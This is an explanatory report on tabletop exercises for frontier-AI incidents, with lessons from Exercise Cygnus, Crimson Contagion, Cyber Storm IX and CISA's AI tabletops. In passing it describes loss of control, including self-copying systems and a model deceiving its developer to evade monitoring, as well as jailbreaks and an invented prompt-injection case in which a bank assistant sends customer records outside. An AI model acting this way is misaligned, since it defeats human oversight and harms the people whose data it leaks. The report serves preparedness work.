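# Tabletop exercises and crisis simulations for AI incidents

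## What a tabletop exercise is and what an AI developer has to rehearse

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which the people who would handle a crisis talk through an invented one, without operating real systems. A facilitator describes the situation and asks them what they would do. Then new information arrives and they have to decide again. Hospitals, energy companies, police forces and computer security teams use the format. Governments, research institutes and AI companies now apply it to severe incidents involving frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

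Official definitions of a tabletop exercise differ mainly in emphasis. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2021) describes "a facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario" in an informal, stress-free setting, based on the organisation's existing plans and policies. The *tabletop materials* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, specifies that the players hold roles in the plan under discussion. However, *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024), a review of academic work, reports that organisers deliberately overwhelm players with information to imitate an emergency.

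A tabletop exercise produces a record of decisions, disagreements and questions that nobody in the room could answer. It does not estimate how likely the crisis is or produce a figure like the one from a bank stress test, which calculates what a given shock would do to the bank's capital.

### Seven types of exercise

Much of the vocabulary comes from the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the exercise doctrine of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The programme is still in use, and FEMA invited public comment on its documentation in June 2026, in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The doctrine has seven types of exercise. People talk in four of them (seminars, workshops, tabletops and games) and respond in real time in the other three (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises), for instance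 by opening communication lines or mobilising staff.

| Type | What participants do | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations on a plan, policy or legal authority | Very little; it gives people a common starting point |
| Workshop | Write something together, such as a procedure or a mutual aid agreement | Whether the parties can agree on a text |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through their response to a scenario | Whether plans make sense and people know their roles |
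| Game | Play in teams under set rules, and live with the consequences of their choices | Strategies, decision points and resource needs |
| Drill | Perform a single function, such as an evacuation | Whether one organisation can carry out that function as written |
| Functional exercise | Run command and coordination in real time, while organisers usually simulate the movement of people and equipment | Whether several functions work together under crisis conditions |
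| Full-scale exercise | Mobilise real staff and resources, often from several agencies | Whether the whole response works in the field |

A tabletop exercise cannot show whether people can do what they say they would do. The head of security at an AI company may say that engineers can revoke every customer's access key in ten minutes, but only a drill in which engineers revoke keys would test that. FEMA advises organisers to consider an operations-based exercise when they want to know whether responders can carry out a plan, and recommends a series of exercises of increasing complexity over several years.

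Tabletops tend to come early in such a series because they cost little. Vykopal and colleagues note that they can be run with pen and paper and that most last from a few hours to a few days. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* distinguishes basic tabletops, in which the group works through a list of problems in a fixed scenario, from advanced ones, in which scripted messages keep changing the scenario and the players' decisions affect what happens next. Most of what follows concerns the advanced form.

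### One exercise from start to finish

An AI developer testing its incident response plan, the written procedure for detecting, escalating, containing and reporting an incident, starts by setting objectives that evaluators can check. "Improve readiness" would be too vague. FEMA asks for objectives that are specific, measurable and time-bound. In its example, city staff must issue a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill, using a named system and following a named annex of the emergency plan. The developer might require the duty officer to find the person with authority to restrict a deployed model, or that person's deputy, within 30 minutes of a credible report.

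The scenario comes after the objectives because it has to create the conditions in which players can meet or miss them. It needs a narrative and enough technical detail to be plausible. Formal hazard analysis can supply some of this material. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a safety engineering method that traces how failures of control lead to losses, and suggests that AI companies share the resulting loss scenarios with governments for use in tabletops. However, one paper in the review by Vykopal and colleagues argues that designers usually simplify the problem too much beforehand, so players get a puzzle with an answer, whereas real emergencies are uncertain and have no obvious solution. It proposes letting players bring unsolved problems of their own. The criticism applies fairly well to AI, because designers can only guess at the correct response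 to a rogue system.

Players in a tabletop exercise do their own jobs. At an AI developer, the players are security staff, the engineers who run the model for customers, lawyers, press officers and an executive who can withdraw a product. The planners normally do not play, since they know the script. Observers watch, evaluators and notetakers record what happens, and a facilitator runs the discussion. CISA (2020) says the facilitator should know the subject and the plans, manage strong personalities and not dominate the conversation. A group that performs badly may have had a bad facilitator, and Vykopal and colleagues cite a study of facilitators' errors, both mistakes and omissions.

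During play the facilitator delivers injects, which are new pieces of information that force a decision. An inject might be an email, a news report or a telephone call from a regulator. FEMA reserves the term for exercises in which people carry out actions, but most organisers also use it for tabletops. In larger exercises the planners keep a master list of each inject's time, supposed sender, recipient, message and expected response, and the objective it serves. Writing down the expected response in advance lets an evaluator say later that something went wrong. Many exercises also divide play into turns, after each of which the scenario jumps forward by hours or weeks.

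Notetakers record what the players decided, what information they used, and which part of the plan they relied on. FEMA wants the notes to leave out who said what, and wants the facilitator to remind players that the exercise is a no-fault environment. People who fear for their reputation will recite the plan and won't mention the parts they have never read.

Immediately after the exercise, the players hold what FEMA calls a hotwash, a short discussion of what went well and badly. The facilitators and evaluators then hold their own debrief. The evaluators draft the after-action report from the notes of both meetings. They compare what happened with what the plan called for and look for the root cause of each difference. If nobody restricted the model for two hours, the plan might name one executive and no deputy, or the deputy might not have known about the role, and each cause needs a different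 fix.

Senior staff review the draft and agree on an improvement plan that gives every corrective action an owner and a deadline. FEMA wants organisations to track each action to completion and to use later exercises to check whether the fix works. Without that check, the developer won't know whether its revised document works in practice.

It is uncertain how much people learn from tabletop exercises. Vykopal and colleagues screened 140 papers from computing and engineering and reviewed 14 in detail. Only three of the 14 dealt with assessing the participants or facilitators. Six evaluated the exercise itself, but none of those six reported a specific research method for the evaluation.

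### The incidents to rehearse

Four kinds of incident recur in the literature on frontier AI, and they start in different ways.

Of the incidents an AI developer has to rehearse, theft of model weights is the closest to an ordinary computer crime. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes.

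A developer discovers a dangerous capability when a test or a customer reveals that a model can do something the developer did not expect. There is no attacker, and perhaps no harm yet. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes the capability thresholds that companies have set for themselves, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and the automation of AI research. As a model approaches a threshold, the companies' policies call for tighter security around its weights and stronger safeguards on its use.

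Misuse means that criminals, terrorists or hostile states use a working model to do harm, often after a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires the company to prepare for scenarios including severe jailbreaks, security incidents involving model weights, and the need to pause training when a model reaches a capability threshold.

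Loss of control is the hardest to define. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), defines it as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that engineers can easily switch off doesn't meet that definition, however alarming its behaviour. The choice of definition matters to scenario writers because Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A tabletop exercise can at least have players state the threshold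 they would use.

Legal definitions are a poor guide to when an exercise should begin. In the California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, theft of model weights or loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that rehearsed only what the definition covers would not practice for the hours when it could still prevent the injury. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, but not the discovery of a dangerous capability.

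### What a developer can do

Most companies offer their strongest models as a service: the weights stay on servers the developer controls or supervises, and customers send requests over the internet. This gives the developer a set of levers. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, listed them for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a model after release, and they sort the options into five groups:

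- **Restrictions on users.** The developer blocks particular people or groups, or closes the service to everyone except an approved list.
- **Limits on frequency.** It caps how many requests users can send, how many actions a model can take in a given time, or how many applications can run on it.
- **Restrictions on capabilities or features.** It filters dangerous outputs, shortens the text a model can hold in view, stops customers from retraining the model, or limits how far it can act on its own.
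- **Restrictions on uses.** It bans high-stakes applications, or cuts the model off from web browsing and other software.
- **Shutdown.** It withdraws the model from the market, powers down the machines that run it, or destroys the model altogether.

Developers can combine these. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company relaxes its limit on prompts per hour, and users discover that the model can now run autonomous agents for long periods. Journalists then find such agents running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the limit for everyone except customers it has approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services, and keeps it in place for several months while it traces the culprits. This milder correction works because the company had drawn up the approved list beforehand.

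Full withdrawal is simpler to order but much more disruptive. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. A model that has been on sale for a year may be built into hospital software or used in a power company's control room, where a sudden shutdown could kill people. The developer would also lose customers to competitors. These consequences give executives a reason to wait for better evidence, and an exercise can expose that delay. Much of the remedy is to prepare contracts that permit restrictions, fallback systems for critical customers, and triggers agreed in advance, some of them automatic.

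### When the weights are gone

All of these corrections require the developer to control users' access to the model. The developer loses that control once a thief has copied the weights or the developer has published them. A thief has no account to block, and only the thief's hardware limits how often the model can be used. Output filters run on the developer's servers, so the copy runs without them. The copy retains any training to refuse dangerous requests, but O'Brien and colleagues note that such training steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability, and someone with the weights can retrain the model. Withdrawing the product would cut off paying customers without affecting the stolen copy. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their scheme because they consider the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there.

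A leak can also harm companies whose own models were not leaked. In a second invented case, the weights of one company's best model leak. Strangers use that model to devise attacks that defeat the filters on another company's more capable model, which begins to give out instructions for an airborne form of rabies. The second company considers limiting its service to approved customers, but users of the leaked model could hack into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws its product completely. It later obtains a copy of the leaked model and trains its own defences against it.

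Loss of control can similarly take away a developer's means of responding, if a system has copied itself onto machines the developer does not run. Most of the remaining options then belong to others. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points to compute providers, the companies that rent out computing hardware, which can suspend the machines a model needs to spread. Gruetzemacher goes further and considers measures against data centres, networks and electricity supply. He separates containment, which stops the system from operating freely, from neutralising the threat, because dormant copies on scattered devices could restart the system once the authorities lift the containment. No AI company can order a national network shutdown, which is a good reason to include officials in the exercise as well as engineers.

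An inject for the developer's exercise might begin with an outside researcher emailing a recording of a jailbreak at 16:40 on a Friday. The recording shows the deployed model, with its safeguards bypassed, breaking into a test copy of a hospital's network. The researcher intends to publish on Monday. The security team has not reproduced the result and wants twelve hours to try. One customer using the model is an ambulance dispatch service.

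The players must now decide, based on one unverified recording, whether to cut off the model's access to outside software for everyone or leave it on overnight. If they cut it off, someone must have the authority to do so, and someone has to phone the dispatch service first. The notetaker records how long the argument lasts and whether anyone opened the plan. Then the facilitator hands over a second message: a complete copy of the model's weights is on a file-sharing site. The restriction the players have just agreed on will not apply to anyone who downloads that copy.

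## Pandemic and cyber exercises before AI, and whether they improved the response

Health ministries and computer security agencies ran large crisis exercises long before anyone rehearsed an AI incident. In a few cases a real crisis followed soon afterwards, so the evaluators' findings can be checked against what happened. The British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in October 2016, and the American government did so in August 2019. Covid-19 reached both countries in January 2020.

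Both were functional exercises, played in real time, as was Cyber Storm IX, the US cyber exercise of 2024. The organisers of all three used tabletops to prepare, so the best-known findings come from a more demanding format than most AI exercises use.

### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus ran from 18 to 20 October 2016. Public Health England completed the official account, *Annex B* (2020), in July 2017, and the government did not originally intend to publish it. More than 950 people took part. They came from the Department of Health and 12 other government departments, the health services, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, six prisons, and eight local resilience forums, which are partnerships of councils, emergency services and others that prepare for local emergencies. Most worked from their usual offices and communicated by email and telephone. The exercise centred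 on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, two of which ministers chaired.

The scenario opened in the seventh week of an outbreak of "swan flu". The virus would affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. A vaccine was on order but had not arrived. On the first day the players decided to consider population-based triage, which means rationing treatment by likely medical benefit once normal care is impossible. The health service also had draft plans for "reverse triage", in which hospitals free beds by moving patients into social care. Local responders doubted that the care system could look after these patients.

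Public Health England concluded that the country's command structures were sound but that its plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It supported this with four broad findings and 22 detailed lessons. Some plans and organisations named in the 2011 national strategy no longer existed. Some players arrived without a plan, or with one so new that nobody had trained on it, and relied on colleagues' memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. When the simulated demand exceeded local capacity, responders had no joint plans for excess deaths, social care or extra hospital care.

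The players' public statements were less candid. During the exercise, health officials announced that the UK was well prepared for swan flu and had robust plans, but they had no communications strategy for triage, the most frightening decision of the three days. The evaluators admitted that the exercise was a poor test of public reaction, because it had no rolling news coverage and the players had no evidence for their assumptions about how people would behave.

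### What became of the 22 lessons

The fullest account of the follow-up to Cygnus is the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024. In February 2017, a committee of ministers chaired by the prime minister, Theresa May, discussed the exercise. They agreed that officials should study more radical ways of slowing transmission, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and consider whether people outside essential services should stay at home. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion, that the country could not cope. The committee then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, whose work plan left out all three subjects.

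The committee never met again. The board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019 because the government had moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring because it seemed to show that everything was in hand.

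There was some follow-up to Cygnus. In September 2018, NHS England sponsored Exercise Pica, which covered primary care (family doctors and similar services), an area Cygnus had left out, according to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Officials also finished a draft pandemic bill and some of the work on excess deaths. But at about the same time, in a paper the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released as *PPP* (2023), they asked a government board to postpone a planned tabletop exercise and to close outstanding Cygnus lessons "where appropriate".

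By the inquiry's count, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020, several months into the real pandemic. The UK government's *Annex A*, a short note on the exercise, states that actions on all 22 recommendations "have been taken forward". Both statements can be true, because officials can take an action forward without completing it. Since a half-finished plan for social care provides no extra beds, the inquiry's count is more useful for judging preparedness.

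Cygnus exposed several of the weaknesses that mattered in 2020, notably the lack of spare capacity in hospitals and social care. However, it simulated influenza rather than a coronavirus, and it was set in week seven of the pandemic, when the virus was already widespread, so the players could not practise stopping it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that no exercise in any of the four nations had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing, mandatory social distancing or lockdown. Officials had to build large-scale testing and tracing from scratch during the emergency.

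The government had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak on a small scale in Exercise Alice, in February 2016, eight months before Cygnus. Players responded to three hospital patients with MERS, a deadly respiratory disease, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. They asked how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people, and they discussed using hotels for isolation. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The Department of Health assigned none of the 12 to anyone and never completed those two. In September 2020, the department acknowledged that a better understanding of the Asian response might have led it to build testing systems earlier.

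Officials also did not compare the two exercises. One involved a coronavirus that hospitals could contain, while the other involved an influenza virus that could not be contained. Asking about a new disease between those extremes might have exposed the gap, but the inquiry found that officials rarely asked such "what if" questions.

### Crimson Contagion and Event 201

The American exercise had more participants and came much closer to the real event. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the Crimson Contagion series between January and August 2019, holding two tabletops and a seminar before a four-day functional exercise in August. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the functional exercise involved 12 states, 87 hospitals, 19 federal departments and agencies, 74 local health departments or regional coalitions, 15 tribal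 nations and pueblos, and more than 100 private health organisations.

In the scenario, tourists fell ill in China with a new strain of H7N9 bird flu and carried it home by air. The first American case appeared in Chicago, and play began 47 days later. Forecasts given to the players projected 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States. The designers chose a severe pandemic to strain the system, so the projected death toll is not evidence of foresight, even though US deaths from Covid-19 passed that figure in the spring of 2021.

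The findings on legal authority were a better guide to what followed. Federal plans put HHS in charge of a pandemic response, but HHS had no way to assign work to other departments and no money to reimburse them. FEMA had a disaster fund, but the Stafford Act, which governs it, does not name an influenza pandemic as a major disaster, and players could not agree on whether the president could use the act for one. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion in new money as soon as scientists identified the virus. It also warned that American factories could not make enough masks, syringes, drugs or vaccines, and that other countries would be trying to buy the same goods.

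Officials were also confused about smaller matters. HHS and FEMA kept their information in separate systems, and each sent its own briefings to the White House, so nobody knew which was official. States did not know how to ask for supplies and could not see why federal officials turned some requests down. Some things worked, including senior officials' remote meetings, which a real pandemic would require.

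In 2020 the United States ran into several of these problems. Congress approved its first emergency package, of about $8.3 billion, in early March, about six weeks after the first confirmed American case. By then hospitals and governments around the world were competing for masks. On 13 March the president declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act, and within days FEMA took over coordination of the federal response from HHS. Federal officials had been confused in August 2019 about who would coordinate such a response, and the government settled the question in the middle of the crisis.

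The government had little time to act on the exercise's findings. HHS dated its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) October and the final version January 2020, the month of the first American case. Nobody could have rewritten the law or built a mask industry in the five months after the exercise. But the problem predated the exercise. HHS had started the series because its responses to the 2009 influenza pandemic, Ebola and Zika had shown how poorly prepared the country was when FEMA was not the lead agency, and players at earlier events in the series had been just as unsure about the Stafford Act.

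Event 201, on 18 October 2019, matched the real pathogen more closely. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held this tabletop exercise in New York, with 15 players from business, government and public health. Its fictional coronavirus spread from pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The organisers recommended closer cooperation between governments and companies, including larger international stockpiles, continued trade and travel, and joint work against false information. When the real pandemic began, the resemblance fed rumours that the organisers had known in advance, and Johns Hopkins had to explain that the scenario was not a prediction. The closer match did little for preparedness, because the players were not testing their own plans and so found no faults to fix, and because the first reports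 from Wuhan came only about ten weeks later.

### Cyber Storm IX

Cyber exercises are held more regularly than pandemic exercises. The Cyber Storm series began in 2006, and CISA now holds an exercise every two years. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) describes three days of play in April 2024, the year the agency also began exercises on AI incidents. More than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations took part, including 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states, 11 partner countries and more than 100 companies. Thirty of the companies were in food and agriculture, the sector hit hardest by the simulated attack.

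In the scenario, an invented group of attackers called the NS9 Snakes exploited mistakes in how customers had set up the computing services they rented from large cloud providers. The group's malicious software gave it administrator access to customers' systems, where it could copy files and launch several attacks at once. Staff from real cloud providers sat in the control room, ready to help any customer who called.

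Few customers called their provider for help. CISA suggests that some players had not discovered the attack by the end and that others could handle it themselves. But many had never closely read the contracts that set out what help they could expect. Many were also surprised that a provider can see little of what its customers store or run, and so could not tell them what the attackers had taken. AI developers and their customers divide responsibility in a similar way, and either side could make the same kind of wrong assumptions about the other.

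The most useful finding for an AI company is that players from every sector in Cyber Storm IX struggled to connect the technical response with the business response. They didn't know when to bring in lawyers, press officers and executives, or how much to tell them. Security staff can trace an intruder, shut down an account or take a server offline, but other people have to decide whether to stop taking orders, what to tell customers, when a legal duty to report begins and whether to speak to the press.

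Some causes were mundane. Some organisations lacked an experienced incident commander or an expert on the affected system, and some had new, inexperienced staff at critical points such as the help desk. Several had no agreed contact list. Some found that the attack had disabled their main communication channel and that they had no backup on record. Teams that had settled their roles beforehand had an easier time. CISA recommends a plan with four levels of communication (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency) and a channel outside the company's own network, because attackers may be reading messages on that network.

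A similar problem arose between organisations. Companies and state officials with security clearances complained that federal agencies still withheld threat information from them. Players, including some from the intelligence agencies, agreed that officials spent too long debating how sensitive information was, even though much of it had come from public sources or companies. Many players also didn't understand how the federal government would coordinate its response to a major attack, although national plans describe this.

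CISA published these findings within five months, far sooner than the British government released the Cygnus report. But CISA's recommendations are harder to enforce, because most of those on cloud security and internal response are addressed to "cloud customers" or "organizations" in general. Each of the hundreds of companies they cover has to decide for itself who will carry them out and by when.

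### Whether exercises improve performance

Large emergencies are rare and no two are alike, so researchers can seldom compare people who rehearsed with people who did not. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* makes this point about the United States, which had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 and had many anecdotes of improvement but little systematic data. Most studies therefore measure outcomes that are easier to observe. Reviewers often sort the results with the Kirkpatrick model, a scheme from training research with four levels: whether participants liked the training, whether they learned anything, whether they later behaved differently at work, and whether the organisation got better results.

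*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on tabletops for ambulance crews and others who treat casualties before they reach hospital. Of the 2,441 records screened, 13 studies qualified, and only one was a randomised trial. Ten studies measured participants' reactions, ten measured learning, and eight scored performance during the exercise. Only two looked at later behaviour and three at results for the organisation. An earlier, broader review cited in the paper, covering 70 studies of tabletop simulation in medicine, found the same concentration on reactions and learning.

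*Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) reviewed 22 papers, of which 19 described live exercises and only two described tabletops. None was a randomised trial, and most findings came from participants' own reports. Participants became more familiar with their plans and more confident. The faults that the exercises exposed, such as poor communication and unclear roles, overlapped with those reported after real disasters, which suggests that exercises find the right problems. But Ledbury and colleagues considered it almost impossible to measure whether an exercise improves a real response.

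A natural experiment in Manchester came close to testing whether exercises improve the response. In March 2017 health staff there held two exercises on mass casualties. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop for 108 people, mostly commanders. In Exercise Socrates, a week later, ambulance and hospital staff worked through 187 simulated casualties of a terrorist attack in real time. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment. For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, nearly all of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. Thirty-six of the 86 had taken part in a recent exercise.

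Respondents who had taken part in an exercise rated their training higher than the others did, at 3.61 on average against 3.06, a statistically significant difference. The two groups rated their own performance at 4.06 and 3.94, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also gave almost identical scores for their organisations' command and coordination, and 79% of each group reported following the major incident plan. Every outcome in the survey is a respondent's opinion of their own preparation or performance, so the results don't support Skryabina and colleagues' description of them as "strong objective evidence" that exercises enhanced the response.

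The survey doesn't show that the exercises failed, either, because staff who had rehearsed guided colleagues who had not, which would narrow any difference between the groups. Interviewees also made specific claims about what changed. Hospitals had fixed problems with blood supply that the exercise revealed. One clinician kept operating theatre space free for head injuries because the exercise had shown that this could save lives. Commanders used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals, although it was still in development, because Socrates had shown that the hospitals could take the numbers. These accounts are better evidence than the ratings because each describes a decision and how the exercise affected it.

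The evidence is weaker for tabletops than for live practice. Of the 28 respondents who attended Socrates, the live exercise, 24 thought it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who attended Elsa, the tabletop. The samples are small, and eight people attended both. Elsa was also mainly for commanders, while Socrates gave hospital staff tasks close to the ones they later performed. Still, an AI company that wants engineers to restrict a model quickly should probably not rely on discussion alone.

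Evidence from other countries is similarly mixed. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers Asia, the Middle East and Africa, countries that had exercised together reported a better response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. However, participants rated exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, which is supposed to be one of their main purposes. The *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* adds that nobody knows how well the usual methods of assessing an exercise work. Overall, the research provides fairly good evidence that people come away more confident and better informed about their plans, but only weak evidence that they then perform better.

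### Findings that nobody acts on

Critics often say that exercises reveal faults that nobody fixes, and the British record supports them. In June 2003, after the first British case of SARS, participants in Exercise Shipshape raised contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and the need for a care home strategy. Exercises over the next 13 years raised most of the same subjects. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that governments had concentrated on holding exercises and writing reports, which "became an end in themselves". This also happens outside governments. Nine of the 22 papers that Ledbury and colleagues reviewed reported no action, and the reviewers suspect that organisers come to treat a big exercise as the goal because staging it takes so much work.

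Defenders reply that this is a failure of follow-up, not of the method. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* argues that a tabletop can expose gaps in plans and resources but is effective only if someone carries out the recommendations. The inquiry broadly agreed. It accepted that exercises are expensive, distract ministers and may simulate the wrong crisis, but judged that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. It concluded that the UK would have been far better prepared for Covid-19 if the government had acted on its past exercises.

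Hospitals in Manchester corrected faults within two months, which supports the reply. But those were small repairs that local managers could make. The recommendation from Cygnus to expand social care capacity needed money, work from several departments and years of attention from ministers. Officials blamed the delay on Operation Yellowhammer, which did take their staff. It also left the government with some 15,000 extra people it could redeploy in 2020, which two ministers argued had helped. The inquiry noted that the readiness board's work was already behind schedule and would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer. Governments are likely to put more urgent work ahead of expensive recommendations, however well the exercise was run.

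The defence does not cover everything. Better follow-up on Cygnus would have produced a better influenza plan, with more hospital and care capacity, but still no mass testing because of the scenario chosen and the week in which play began. Follow-up can also do harm when it consists of a committee, because ministers may assume that the committee is dealing with the problem, as Hancock's reassurance shows. They could not have assumed this before the exercise, when there was no such board.

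Secrecy made it less likely that the problems these exercises found would be fixed. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report only in 2020, after another body went to court. The association learned of Exercise Alice in 2022, and its chief executive told the inquiry that knowing about quarantine would have changed councils' planning. In the United States, HHS restricted the Crimson Contagion report to people with a need to know, and released it in September 2020 in response to a freedom of information request.

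The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, running from the first outbreak through several waves, with outside experts to challenge the planners. It also said governments should publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and within six months an action plan that states who will do what. These deadlines would make it harder for governments to quietly drop a finding. But the inquiry allows an exception for national security, and an exercise about stolen model weights or a model that can attack hospitals would often qualify. The organisers of such an exercise will need another way to make sure the findings reach the people who can act on them.

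## The US government's AI cyber exercises with industry

In 2024, CISA held its first AI exercises, two tabletops on attacks against AI systems. It planned them around a document that companies could use afterwards, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which it published in January 2025. The playbook explains what a company should tell the government about such an attack. CISA ran the exercises and produced the playbook through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with private companies that dates from 2021. The US Army instead used its April 2026 exercise to ask technology executives how AI could defend the Army's networks.

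### Reston and San Francisco

The first exercise took place on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. It lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI specialists. CISA named 13 participating companies. Five specialise in security: Palo Alto Networks, HiddenLayer, Protect AI, Cranium and Robust Intelligence. The others were OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, IBM, Cisco, Palantir and Scale AI. Officials came from the FBI, the National Security Agency, the defence and justice departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to CyberScoop (2024), the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand sent observers.

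OpenAI was the only one of the 13 whose main business is training frontier models. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list, although CISA said other technology firms also attended.

CISA did not reveal the scenario on the day of the exercise. Clayton Romans of the JCDC said only that it covered "threats we are seeing now", according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA later published the scenario document, and WaterISAC's *CISA Hosts AI-based Tabletop Exercise* encouraged water utilities to reuse it in their own exercises. The document has three modules, each with injects, discussion questions and a list of the outcomes the designers wanted from the discussion.

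FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that the players had to work out what kind of incident they faced, what information to share and how companies and agencies should work together. Romans wanted newcomers and experienced companies to agree on a common vocabulary. The objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* include examining how companies respond to a "multistage AI incident" and finding weaknesses in industry and government response plans.

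The sharing problem can change from one module to the next, as in this invented example, which is not CISA's scenario. In the first module, a bank's AI assistant, running on a model rented from a developer, starts approving loans that it should refer to staff. The bank cannot tell whether this is a fault or an attack, so it has to decide whether to tell anyone yet. In the second, engineers find hidden instructions in documents that applicants uploaded, and discover that the assistant has sent customer records to an outside address. The bank has the documents, but only the developer can check whether its other customers have received similar ones. By the third, two more banks have the same problem, and CISA asks for samples. The documents contain personal data, and the developer worries that a public warning would teach other criminals the technique.

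CISA held its second exercise in September 2024 at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. It simulated an incident in financial services. This time the players included organisations that use AI to run critical infrastructure, and they worked from a draft of the playbook. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises combined, so the second was probably larger.

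Testing a draft on the people who would have to use it is good practice. CISA finished the playbook about four months after the exercise, far sooner than the British government acted on Cygnus, though CISA had a much easier task because it only had to write a document. When it announced the playbook, CISA did not list the faults that players had found in the draft, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the exercise changed it.

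### What the playbook asks companies to share

Sharing under the playbook is voluntary and separate from any legal duty to report an incident. The playbook's checklist for companies reporting an incident or a vulnerability covers what happened, how the company detected it, which AI systems and users it affected, what technical traces the attacker left and how the company has responded. CISA also wants companies to share suspicious activity and trends before they have an incident to report.

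A company can send this information to the JCDC by email or through CISA's online reporting form. It can mark the material with Traffic Light Protocol labels, which set how far recipients may share it. Red restricts it to the individuals who receive it, amber and green allow wider sharing, and clear allows anyone to publish it.

CISA then checks the report and compares it with other information it holds. It may warn other victims, publish an alert, pass technical details to security companies or bring partners together to plan a joint response. CISA describes these as actions it "may take", so a company that reports an attack has no guarantee of help.

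Companies also need some assurance that a report will not be used against them. To provide this, the playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency. The act protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share technical information about cyber threats, and exempts that information from freedom of information requests.

Lucas, who took part in the CISA exercises, doubted in *Thoughts* that better channels would be enough. He praised the way CISA ran the session and wanted more like it, but considered "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve as a whole. A large group may include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, and a company may be happy to tell the Department of Justice something that it would not tell the Department of Defense. In his view, even companies that know whom to contact may stay silent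 because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits. The playbook's labels and legal protections reduce those risks, but they give a company little reason to report an embarrassing breach that nobody else has noticed.

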